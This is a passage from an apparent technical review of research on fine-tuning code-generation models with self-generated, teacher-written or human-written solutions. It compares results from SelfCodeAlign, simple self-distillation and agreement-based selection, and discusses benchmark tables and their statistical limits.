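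- **Cleaner format.** Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 extract only the code and comments from each model's answer, so surrounding explanations cannot account for the gains on code. Consistent naming and layout still could, and these also make a program more familiar, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

The best attempt to separate the effect of wording from that of content used mathematics and commonsense questions. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then put the lower-perplexity version of each answer in one training set and the other version in a second. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the more familiar, lower-perplexity answers and 23.1% after training on the others. The two sets were meant to have the same content, so this is good evidence that wording matters. But a forced paraphrase may also be less clear than the original, and the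 experiment did not include code.

Other results from the same work show that perplexity is an incomplete measure of how useful answers are for training. GPT-4's rewrites of the human algebra answers in its own words had a perplexity of 3.51 under Mistral, and training on them gave a score of 31.0%. The detailed step-by-step versions, which kept more of the human wording, had a lower perplexity of 2.62, but training on them gave only 22.3%. Long answers can have low average perplexity because they contain many predictable tokens, whether or not they are useful for training.

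Correctness does not explain the advantage of model-written code either. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 354 MBPP solutions written either by people or by Gemma 2 27B, a larger model. All three scored higher with the model-written solutions, even when every one of those solutions failed at least one test. The failing programs covered the same tasks as the human ones, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the difference. Chandra and colleagues compared each run's highest test score, which can exaggerate differences on a test set of only 200 tasks.

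Familiarity plausibly explains part of the gap between human and model-written solutions as training data for code. It fits that gap better than length or correctness does, but it does not predict which model-written set will work best.

### Newer models and harder problems

The largest recent gap comes from Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on about 2,600 problems from the practice site LeetCode, using either human solutions from GitHub or solutions from the 32B model of the same family. Both sets had passed tests. The results depended heavily on the benchmark:

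| Benchmark | Human solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 55.5% | 79.9% |
| MBPP | 53.4% | 77.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to February 2025 | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| New LeetCode problems | 10.9% | 12.5% |

On the new LeetCode problems, the gap is four problems out of 256. It would probably be larger if the human solutions had made the model a much worse programmer. Xia and colleagues note that the human code often had few comments and little reasoning, so the two training sets also differed in format. They wrote the training prompts in the style of LiveCodeBench, and the large gaps appeared on the two benchmarks whose prompts look different. Training on bare code may therefore have hurt the model's ability to respond to other kinds of prompt more than its ability to solve problems.

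The hard benchmarks may also have been too difficult for any small training set to matter. Training on four other data sets, with between 9,500 and 111,100 examples, gave LiveCodeBench scores of only 15.1% to 16.9%. The smaller gap on hard problems could therefore reflect the limits of a 7B model.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* found no advantage for model-written code. The researchers fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B on either human-written or model-written solutions to the same problems, and the two versions' average scores were within one point of each other. They tested on six benchmarks and averaged three training runs, so the result is less likely than most to be due to chance. However, every training mixture also included 70,000 examples of public contest code, which would make any difference between the two sources look smaller.

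These 2025 experiments trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on solutions written by a teacher model when the solutions weren't human-written. They show that model-written solutions can still train newer small models better than human code, but not that they always do. They also don't show whether this holds for the strongest current models, which have little to learn from their own solutions to short exercises.

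## Does self-generated data do better than data from a stronger model?

In the broadest comparison on code, self-generated data gave a higher score than a stronger teacher's data in five of ten pairings and a lower score in the other five. The teacher's data helped most when the student was weak.

One reason to expect mixed results is that a teacher adds correct programs for problems the student almost never solves, but its programs also bring a greater data-model shift. If a student's pass rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has about a 6% chance of writing a passing program in 64 attempts, so test filtering will usually drop the problem. A teacher with a pass rate of 50% will almost certainly supply a solution, but by the minimum-distance result, the teacher's solutions will lie more than log 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the student.

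On problems the student usually solves, the teacher's programs differ from the student's mostly in method and style. Some of the teacher's choices may be better, but learning them requires the student to change more than training on its own programs does.

### The SelfCodeAlign pipeline

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, built a pipeline in which one model writes the tasks, the solutions and the tests, and then trains on the results. They used base models, which can continue a text but have had no training in following instructions. The pipeline has six steps:

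1. Collect seed functions. The researchers took about 5.4 million documented Python functions from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. They removed functions that failed a type checker, had poor documentation, nearly duplicated another function or overlapped with a benchmark problem, which left about 250,000.
2. List the concepts. The base model reads a seed function and names the programming ideas in it.
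3. Write a task. The model turns these concepts into a new exercise, with a random difficulty and a random type, such as a function or a class.
4. Write solutions and tests. The model samples several responses to each task at temperature 0.7, each with its own tests.
5. Run the tests. Responses that fail drop out, and one passing response per task goes into the training set at random.
6. Fine-tune the same base model on the tasks and the chosen responses.

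In one example, the seed function extracts the domain from an email address. The model listed concepts such as URL manipulation, then wrote a task asking for a class that extracts domains, splits URLs and searches text. The data still depend on human input, since people wrote the seed functions and the researchers designed 21 worked examples for the prompts.

As in the Code Llama recipe, a solution and its tests can contain the same mistake. One published task is to count the non-overlapping copies of a substring, but it gives three as the answer for "aba" in "abababa", when the right answer is two. The model's solution counted overlapping copies, and its tests checked for the same wrong number.

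The full pipeline produced 74,000 training examples with CodeQwen1.5 7B, an open code model. Training the model on them raised its HumanEval+ score from 45.7% to 67.1%. Training it on OctoPack, a set built largely from human-written changes to GitHub projects, raised the score only to 50.6%.

### Five students and five data-writing models

To compare data sources, Wei and colleagues ran the whole pipeline with each of five models, starting from the same 37,000 seed functions. They then fine-tuned the models on their own data and on each other's. The table shows the HumanEval+ scores, with one column for each student and results for self-generated data in bold. Models are ordered from weakest to strongest by their scores before fine-tuning, shown in brackets.

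| Model that wrote the data | StarCoder2 3B (27.4) | Llama 3 8B (29.3) | StarCoder2 15B (37.8) | DeepSeek-Coder 33B (44.5) | CodeQwen1.5 7B (45.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | **35.4** | – | – | – | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1 | **42.7** | – | – | 54.9 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 39.0 | 40.2 | **55.5** | – | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 53.0 | **65.9** | 59.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 40.2 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | **65.2** |

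Wei and colleagues conclude that a model may learn more from its own data than from a slightly stronger teacher's, but that data from a clearly stronger teacher is better. For example, StarCoder2 3B scored 35.4% after training on its own data, 34.1% with data from the slightly stronger Llama 3 8B, and 42.1% with data from the clearly stronger DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

Other results do not fit this pattern. DeepSeek-Coder started 15 points ahead of Llama 3 8B, yet Llama scored slightly higher with its own data (42.7%) than with DeepSeek-Coder's (41.5%). CodeQwen started 16 points ahead of Llama, but Llama scored only 0.6 points higher with CodeQwen's data than with its own. StarCoder2 15B had two teachers of similar strength, 6.7 and 7.9 points ahead of it. It scored 2.5 points lower with DeepSeek-Coder's data than with its own, and 1.8 points higher with CodeQwen's.

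Across all ten pairings of a student with a stronger teacher, students trained on the teacher's data solved on average about one more problem out of 164 than those trained on self-generated data. That advantage comes entirely from StarCoder2 3B. The other three students with a stronger teacher scored higher after training on self-generated data in four of six pairings.

CodeQwen also improved when trained on data from each weaker model, including a gain of 3.1 points with data from StarCoder2 3B. These models solve fewer problems than CodeQwen, so their data are unlikely to have taught it much new programming. More likely, CodeQwen learned how to respond to instructions, which base models have not been trained to do. This probably also explains part of every gain in the table.

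### How much the matrix can show

The gap between 35.4% and 34.1% on HumanEval+ is two of 164 problems, or 1.2 points, so it could easily be chance. With that few problems, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise, because they will succeed and fail on many of the same ones. But if they disagreed on 20 problems, the standard error of the difference would still be about 2.7 points.

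The gap between 35.4% and 42.1% is 11 problems, or about two standard errors if the two models disagreed on 30 problems. This is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek-Coder's data helped StarCoder2 3B more than its own data did. However, this is the largest of ten differences, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

Each data-writing model made up its own tasks and tests, so the problems varied along with the solutions. The problems also affect the score. After training on data it had written itself, CodeQwen scored 65.2% when it had listed concepts before writing the tasks and 59.8% when it had written them directly from the seed functions. This 5.4-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between self-generated and teacher-generated data in the matrix.

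The training sets also differed in size, from 11,000 examples written by Llama 3 8B to 16,000 written by CodeQwen. Wei and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for self-generated data and 0.00002 for data from other models because they found these worked best. Using a different rate for each source makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes it harder to tell why one source did better.

### GPT-4o on the same tasks

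Wei and colleagues removed one of these problems by having both models answer the same tasks. They took the tasks from the full CodeQwen run and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, write one response to each at temperature 0. CodeQwen solved 108 benchmark problems (65.9%) after training on GPT-4o's responses and 110 (67.1%) after training on its own.

The comparison favoured CodeQwen's own data in two ways. CodeQwen's responses had passed tests, while GPT-4o's had not been tested. In a smaller experiment on CodeQwen's data, training only on passing responses instead of randomly chosen ones added 3.6 points, so filtering could account for the whole difference between the two sources. The comparison also used only tasks that CodeQwen had already solved, at least according to its own tests. GPT-4o therefore couldn't provide solutions to tasks that CodeQwen was unable to solve, which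 is the main advantage of a stronger teacher.

The result still supports the narrower conclusion that, on tasks within its reach, a 7B model learned about as much from its own filtered programs as from GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. It did better with its own programs than with two public data sets from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, where it scored 59.1% and 61.6%. But those data sets had different tasks, so they are weaker evidence about the solutions.

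A weak model also takes less compute per sample, so a developer can draw more samples. Rozière and colleagues used their 7B model to write solutions for Code Llama because this was more efficient than drawing fewer samples per question from their 34B model with the same compute.

### Teachers that reason at length

The models in the SelfCodeAlign matrix write fairly short answers. Many newer teacher models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final program, which a small base model rarely does on its own. Training on their output can teach the small model to reason this way, in addition to teaching it individual solutions.

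*X-Coder* (2026) trained a 7B model on invented contest problems with solutions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. After SFT, the student solved 60.3% of LiveCodeBench v5 and 53.5% of v6. Reinforcement learning added only two or three points. The 7B model that Xia and colleagues trained on solutions from a teacher without long reasoning reached 15.4% on recent LiveCodeBench problems. The gap is far too wide to come from sampling noise, but the two experiments differed in much more than the teacher. *X-Coder* is evidence that a strong teacher can greatly improve a small model. It did not train a version on the student's own solutions, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

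The result can be very different for a student that already reasons well. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) compared several sources of training solutions for an 8B Qwen model. Training on solutions written entirely by a teacher lowered the model's score on OJBench, a set of programming-contest problems, by 10.02%. The score generally fell further as the teacher contributed more to the solutions. Self-distillation also lowered the score substantially, and a method based on rejection sampling kept the model more stable but did not improve it.

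The only method that improved the student on all four coding benchmarks had the teacher and student write the training solutions together. The teacher could contribute up to 77.65% of the tokens without causing a loss, which suggests that the losses with other methods came from parts of the teacher's text that clashed with how the student normally writes, rather than from its content. Those losses also suggest that SFT can hurt a heavily trained model more than a base model, whichever source the solutions come from.

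### Choosing teacher data that suit the student

Another approach is to keep only the teacher's solutions that are closest to what the student would write. Perplexity is the obvious measure of this, but it favours wordy answers. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that deliberately redundant answers to commonsense questions could have lower perplexity than GPT-4o's direct answers, although the student was unlikely to write that way.

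They proposed a measure called self-aligned perplexity. It works as follows:

1. The student answers a small sample of the training questions, for example 50.
2. For each question, the prompt shows the student's answer to a different question as an example of style.
3. The researchers measure the perplexity of a teacher's answer after this prompt.
4. They average the results for each combination of teacher and instructions, and use the combination with the lowest average to write the full training set.

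The example makes answers in the student's own style more probable and other answers less probable. Across 16 tasks and three students, this method averaged 64.19%, 0.66 points above always using the best single combination. Only one of the tasks (MBPP) was coding, so the average is weak evidence of how the method performs on code.

The MBPP results are still useful for comparing teachers. The published averages appear to count the second of three training runs twice, so the scores below are recalculated from the individual runs:

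| Source of the solutions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.1% | 43.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 48.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.9% | 48.8% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o mini is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4o, but its solutions trained two of the students just as well and Qwen2.5 better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best teacher for Mistral but had no such advantage with Qwen2.5. These differences are not very reliable, since Llama's scores ranged from 45.7% to 50.7% across three runs with Claude's solutions. But they are no evidence that the strongest available teacher is always best. For Qwen2.5, human solutions were about as good as those from GPT-4o and Claude.

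In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) tested a simpler rule on code. Rollouts are the samples a model writes during reinforcement learning, and developers normally throw them away. Tiwari and colleagues saved 61,440 programs from the training of a 4B teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used them to train other models.

For each of 3,252 tasks with at least one correct program, they kept one program in one of several ways. One was to choose at random. Another, called GRAPE, comes from earlier work by Zhang, Dai and Peng and keeps the correct program with the highest average log-probability per token under the student. They also tried a two-stage method, which started with SFT on the 338 tasks that the teacher had solved every time. It then used pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the remaining tasks to train the student to prefer the correct ones. For comparison,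 the finished teacher wrote fresh solutions to a larger set of tasks, which gave 16,702 examples. Each cell gives the HumanEval+ score first and then the MBPP+ score, in percent:

| Student | Before training | Random rollout | Most probable under student | Two-stage method | Fresh solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 / 14.0 | 8.5 / 4.2 | 10.1 / 5.0 | 21.3 / 23.3 | 22.8 / 17.5 |
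| SmolLM3 3B | 17.6 / 30.0 | 41.0 / 50.8 | 41.6 / 51.2 | 43.4 / 51.0 | 44.4 / 55.1 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 25.7 / 23.5 | 28.4 / 21.0 | 28.0 / 27.0 | 28.4 / 26.0 | 21.4 / 24.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.2 / 48.8 | 73.9 / 64.4 | 74.8 / 62.8 | 76.4 / 65.0 | 76.8 / 65.5 |

Choosing solutions by the student's own probabilities did about one point better than choosing at random, averaged over the eight results. Most of that gain came from LFM2.5 on MBPP+. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the same rule gained nearly three points. So the evidence for selecting familiar solutions is weaker for code than for mathematics.

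Selection also did not prevent Qwen2.5 1.5B from losing about half its HumanEval+ score after training on randomly chosen correct rollouts. A response could pass the tests and still be a poor training example, because the test program ran only the code block, while SFT trained the student on the teacher's entire response. One randomly chosen response contained a correct function followed by thousands of tokens of unrelated text, including code for requesting permissions on Android phones.

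High probability does not guarantee clean text either. The researchers also tried keeping the program to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, which needs no extra computation for each student. This method worked about as well as using the student's probabilities. It picked a clean solution of 114 tokens for the task with the Android code, but for another task it picked a correct program followed by the word "assistant" repeated up to the length limit, because each repetition was almost certain given the ones before. Across all tasks, 34 of the programs it chose reached the length limit, compared with 14 of those chosen at random. A limit on length or repetition would remove many such cases.

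The two-stage method scored 0.89 points higher than fresh solutions on average (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.91), so the two were about equal. Tiwari and colleagues trained each version once, so the interval reflects only the noise in testing. The two methods also differed in the number of tasks and in the use of incorrect programs, so the result is limited evidence about the choice of solutions.

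Qwen3 4B is a special case because its teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, not a separate stronger model. Training the original model on the finished teacher's solutions brought its HumanEval+ score to 76.8%, slightly above the teacher's 74.9%. Reinforcement learning had made the model a better source of its own training data.

### What laboratories use

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that training the 8B and 70B models on data from a larger model significantly improved their coding. But in early experiments, training the largest model, 405B, on its own data did not help and could even make it worse. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. If the self-generated data was unfiltered, this result is expected, because the gradients from a model's unfiltered samples cancel on average.

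Meta addressed this by adding information from running the code. Llama 3 wrote a solution and unit tests, and Meta checked the solution with a parser, a code checker and the tests. If any check failed, Meta gave the model the error messages and had it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million. Revision lets a model produce programs it would seldom write on the first attempt, so it provides some of the benefit of a stronger teacher model without needing one.

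DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve the model that generated its data. Tiwari and colleagues note that, according to the company's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek kept about 600,000 reasoning samples, on code and other subjects, after rejection sampling from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint.

Recent models for coding contests train on both external data and their own programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes versions of two NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nano learned from 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Ultra from 477,642, even though Ultra has 550 billion parameters. The developers requested more solutions to the harder problems, which offsets the bias towards easy ones. Nano then learned from its own attempts at 2,847 problems through reinforcement learning.

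*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adds on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher's probabilities provide the training signal. The student learns from the teacher without copying its programs. For reinforcement learning on code, the developers used an outside model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, to filter the problems. They had it try each problem eight times and dropped the ones it solved every time. The model in training wrote all the programs for the remaining problems, roughly 3,500, with 16 attempts at each.

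## How much of the gain comes from the tests?

Only a small part of a base model's gain comes from the tests. A base model improves a great deal just from training on complete answers to programming tasks, even if many of the answers are wrong. For models that already follow instructions, the results conflict. Apple researchers raised the scores of six models without any tests, while in other experiments training a model on its own unchecked programs made no difference or lowered its score.

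### Passing, random and failing responses

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of the filter in their SelfCodeAlign pipeline by changing how they chose a response for each task. CodeQwen1.5 7B wrote the responses and the tests, then trained on one of these selections:

| Responses in the training set | Examples | Share that passed | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.7% |
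| Failing only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% |
| Random | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6% |
| Random, larger set | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6% |
| Passing only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% |

Training on passing responses raised the score by 19.5 points, and training only on failing responses raised it by 12.2. The gap between passing and random responses is six problems out of 164, which could be due to chance. The gap between passing and failing responses is twelve problems, or a little over two standard errors if the two models disagreed on 30 problems.

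Two features of the experiment make the comparison harder to interpret. CodeQwen's tests were sometimes wrong, so some of the "failing" responses were probably correct. The passing set also included only tasks whose tests the model had passed at least once, while the random set included tasks it had never passed. Some of the 3.6-point advantage of passing responses over random ones may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

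A base model can learn how to respond to instructions even from failing programs, and the results of the full SelfCodeAlign run suggest that this is mostly what CodeQwen learned. Its HumanEval+ score rose by 21.4 points, but it gained only 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench problems released since May 2023 and 0.6 points on CanItEdit, a benchmark of code editing. On ClassEval, which tests whether models can write Python classes, its score for individual methods fell by 0.2 points. It made a larger gain, 6.7 points, on DS-1000, a set of data science tasks. If CodeQwen had become much better at programming, it would probably have improved more evenly.

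### Training on unchecked samples

The method in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* has no correctness filter at all. It works as follows:

1. Sample one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, at a chosen temperature and usually with the least probable tokens excluded.
2. Remove empty responses and single-line stubs, without running any code.
3. Fine-tune the same model on everything that is left.

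For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.6. They drew each token from the 20 most probable, with nucleus sampling at 80%. They tested the trained model at a temperature of 0.9. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | v6, one attempt | v6, five attempts | v5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2% | 23.0 → 24.0% | 12.7 → 13.5% |
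| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5% | 41.0 → 56.8% | 34.3 → 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8% | 67.5 → 71.4% | 59.6 → 63.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3% | 53.5 → 71.6% | 45.8 → 54.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2% | 76.7 → 80.2% | 69.1 → 69.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4% | 86.1 → 88.0% | 67.6 → 70.7% |

Version 6 has only 131 problems, so the gain for Qwen3-30B-Instruct is about 17 problems and the gain for Qwen3-30B-Thinking is about three. The published gain for GPT-OSS-20B on version 6 can't be right, because it is 5.3 points overall but no more than 3.3 points at any level of difficulty, and an average can't be larger than all of its parts. The scores by difficulty imply a gain of just over one point.

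The two Qwen instruct models improved by far the most, mainly on harder problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 18.3% to 33.6% on hard v6 problems with one attempt, and from 31.1% to 54.1% with five. The gain was larger with five attempts, so the model did more than produce its most common solution more often, which would have helped single attempts more.

Changing the sampling temperature alone did not match these gains. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% on v6 across many temperatures, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the best of these. The search for good training settings used v6 itself, which may have inflated that lead somewhat. The 8.5-point gain on v5, which has 374 problems, is better evidence that the improvement is real.

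### Why unchecked samples can help

Changing the temperature and the range of available tokens kept the gradients from canceling, which they would have done with the model's ordinary samples. The training target was a reshaped version of the model's own output distribution, even though nobody had checked the programs.

The researchers explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the variable name that must follow an opening bracket. At a "fork", several tokens could lead to a good solution, such as the first word of a function body, which might start a loop or a recursive call. Locks need a low temperature because any other token is a mistake, while forks benefit from a higher one because the best approach may not start with the most likely token. A single temperature for the whole program is therefore a compromise.

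Small error rates at locks compound quickly. If a program has 200 locks and the model has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong token at each, only 13% of its programs get every lock right. If the chance falls to 0.1%, 82% do.

Excluding improbable tokens during sampling affects the two kinds of position differently. At a lock it removes nearly everything except the right token, while at a fork several good options survive. The training loss at one position shows how the model learns this. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that survive, $K_\theta$ the total probability that the model in training gives them, $q$ the distribution of the sampled tokens and $T$ the sampling temperature. Then, apart from a constant,

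$$L(\theta) = -\log K_\theta + (1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big) + T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\theta,T}(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

- The term $-\log K_\theta$ falls as the model moves probability from excluded tokens to surviving ones. It has the same form as the $\log(1/Z)$ cost of test filtering, with surviving tokens in place of passing programs.
- In the middle term, $H_{1/T}$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the surviving tokens. At temperatures above 1 its coefficient is negative, so training favours a more even spread. At temperatures below 1 it does the opposite.
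- The KL term keeps the model's preferences among the surviving tokens close to the original ones. Here $p_{\theta,T}$ is the model's distribution after applying temperature $T$.

Training can sharpen locks while leaving forks open. Changing the original model's temperature can't fully reproduce this, because the same temperature applies to both, and the usual cut-offs can only keep the top of the model's existing ranking.

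The researchers illustrated this with an artificial example, in which a run must start on a right path, make a good choice at one fork and then pick the right token at three locks. The original model gives the right token at each lock a probability of 75%, so it gets through all three 42% of the time. After training, the probability is 94.8% per lock, or 85% for all three. With each model at its best temperature, which is 0.64 before training and 2.09 after, the overall success rate rises from 8.3% to 13.8%. Because the researchers chose the probabilities, the example shows only that the mechanism is possible. In the real Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they found that training moved probability towards the top-ranked tokens and that raising the temperature then brought in more alternatives, which fits the explanation.

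### A training set that was mostly unusable

If simple self-distillation works by reshaping probabilities, it should not need good programs as training data. To test this, the researchers sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 with no tokens excluded. About 62% of the responses contained no extractable code, and others began as sensible Python but turned into a mix of languages. A model trained on this set still improved on LiveCodeBench v6, from 42.4% to 48.1% with one attempt and from 53.5% to 64.0% with five.

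The 48.1% score is the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, so it is probably an overestimate. But 62 of the 100 beat the original model's score, which would be unlikely if the training had no effect. The gains also depended on excluding improbable tokens at test time, and the score fell below the original model's at a test temperature of 1.3 or more.

The theory doesn't fully explain this result. A model that fitted untruncated samples perfectly would behave just like the original model at a higher temperature, so changing the original's temperature should work equally well. Either the temperature search missed the right setting, or the gain came from training not fitting the samples perfectly. The researchers did not report how many of the responses with code were correct. The experiment shows that a model can improve by training on very poor data, but it doesn't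 rule out a contribution from the correct programs in the set.

### Results outside contest programming

The researchers also tested five of the models on tasks unlike the training problems. The two 30B models' scores changed by no more than about two points on competition mathematics, short Python and shell programs, predicting what code does, and general knowledge.

The smaller models changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell programs and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 39.5% to 49.6% at predicting a program's output. Llama 3.1 8B improved on all the code tasks, but its 2024 AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, in many cases because it answered with a block of code instead of a number. It had learned this habit from its training set, and filtering the contest programs for correctness would not have prevented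 it.

### When self-generated data do harm

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got the opposite result with a similar method. They sampled solutions to about 9,000 coding questions from Qwen3-4B, and training the model on the unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. They then had the model judge its own solutions in three stages, for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. Training only on solutions for which every judgement was favourable raised its coding score by 8.3 points. The filter used no tests or outside answers, so the model could recognise some of its own mistakes well enough for the filter to help.

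Sampling settings may partly explain the different results. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, where the middle term of the loss makes the model's output less varied. The Apple researchers used 1.1 to 1.6 for their Qwen models. However, they also used 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which improved, so temperature alone can't explain the difference. The two experiments also used different versions of Qwen3-4B.

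Self-generated data can also harm a software agent, even after filtering. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, on trajectories it had generated itself. Training on 239 filtered trajectories from chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 63.2%. Training instead on 2,786 trajectories from single pull requests, apparently with the same filter, lowered the score to 16.6%.

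The filter used a copy of GLM-4.6 instead of tests. The model compared each change with the one the project's programmers had made and scored how well they matched. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written comments and could revise its work up to three times. The filter dropped trajectories that still fell short. The filtered data therefore also contained information from human code, through the choice of trajectories and possibly through the comments.

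The 2.4-point gain is twelve problems out of 500, so it could be chance, but the loss is far too large for that. There are several plausible reasons why a model's own data could do so much more harm here than in simple self-distillation:

- Agent trajectories are long. Those from the chains averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, and a wrong turn early in such a long record can lead to many more bad actions for the model to imitate.
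- GLM-4.6 was already a capable agent, so it had little to learn from the general form of the task and a lot to lose.
- The filter judged the finished change, not the steps that led to it. An accepted trajectory may still contain aimless searching or ignored errors, both of which the researchers observed in the original model.

The experiment did not test these explanations separately. The researchers call the filter pivotal to performance, but the result for single pull requests suggests that the choice of tasks also matters a great deal. Training on nearly 60,000 trajectories from other models also lowered GLM-4.6's score, to 18.4%, so further training could evidently make the model worse quite easily.

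### Agreement between programs instead of tests

Tests need correct answers, which are often harder to get than problems or inputs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UCoder*, replaced the answers with agreement between a model's own samples. Their idea is that correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a programming problem and about 100 inputs for it.
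2. It writes 128 programs, which the researchers run on all the inputs.
3. They discard programs that crash or time out on more than 20% of the inputs.
4. They group the remaining programs by their outputs and choose the largest group.
5. From that group they take the program that runs successfully on the most inputs, with low perplexity as a further criterion, and use it for SFT.

The mathematical guarantee for choosing the largest group of programs with matching outputs depends on the probability $p$ that two wrong programs give the same output on one input. With $n$ programs and $m$ inputs, the chance that the largest group is wrong is at most $n^2 p^m$, plus the chance that there are too few correct programs. For 128 programs and 100 inputs, $n^2 p^m$ is about 0.000003 if $p$ is 0.8, but about 97 if $p$ is 0.95, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never above 1. The guarantee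 is least reliable when the model misreads the problem in the same way each time, because the wrong programs could then agree on every input.

Wu and colleagues compared agreement with other ways of choosing programs, using three Qwen2.5-Coder base models. Each cell gives the HumanEval+ score and then the MBPP+ score, in percent:

| Model | Base model | Random successful program | Lowest perplexity | Agreement |
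|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.0 / 62.9 | 64.6 / 56.6 | 70.7 / 59.3 | 67.1 / 63.0 |
| 14B | 57.9 / 66.7 | 76.2 / 60.1 | 77.4 / 63.5 | 76.8 / 64.0 |
| 32B | 60.4 / 68.2 | 79.3 / 69.6 | 76.2 / 67.5 | 78.0 / 72.2 |

On HumanEval+, all the selection methods gave large gains, as in SelfCodeAlign, and agreement was never the best. On MBPP+, agreement beat random choice by 2.6 to 6.4 points, but it clearly improved on the base model only at 32B. Averaged over all ten benchmark scores Wu and colleagues reported, it beat random choice by about two to three points at each model size. So for these base models too, training on almost any reasonable answers helped more than choosing the right ones.

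Further rounds helped the 7B model most. After six rounds, it reached 76.8% on HumanEval+ and 72.2% on MBPP+, compared with 84.1% and 71.7% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. The 7B results for rounds two and four are identical on all ten measures, probably because of an error in the published table, so the scores at individual rounds are less reliable.

Selecting programs by agreement worked less well for instruction-tuned models. In *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026) sampled 15 programs per problem for nearly 20,000 problems and trained three such models on the program for each problem that agreed most with the others. Every model's average score fell, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. When a model can't solve a problem, this method selects its most common mistake.

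Zhang and colleagues got better results by first dropping the problems on which the programs disagreed most and those on which they all behaved alike. They then trained the models to prefer high-agreement programs over low-agreement ones, giving less weight to uncertain cases. This raised the three average scores by 1.1 to 2.8 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, disagreement between outputs had a correlation of −0.72 with the true pass rate, compared with only −0.35 for the programs' negative log-likelihood. Running the programs, even without any correct answers, was therefore a much better way to tell which problems the model could solve than using its own probabilities.

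### Correctness with the amount of data held fixed

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran the cleanest test of correctness itself. They first trained Qwen3-4B briefly on 300 solutions to introductory APPS problems, so that it already knew the format. They then sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 other problems and built training sets of 1,300 programs each. On 470 new problems, where the model started at 20.4%, its score changed as follows:

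- Programs that passed every test raised it by 5.15 points.
- Programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points.
- Programs that were valid Python but did not pass every test changed it by −0.10 points.

In a further experiment they kept the problems and the number of programs the same and varied only the share that passed:

| Share of programs that passed | Gain in percentage points |
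|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
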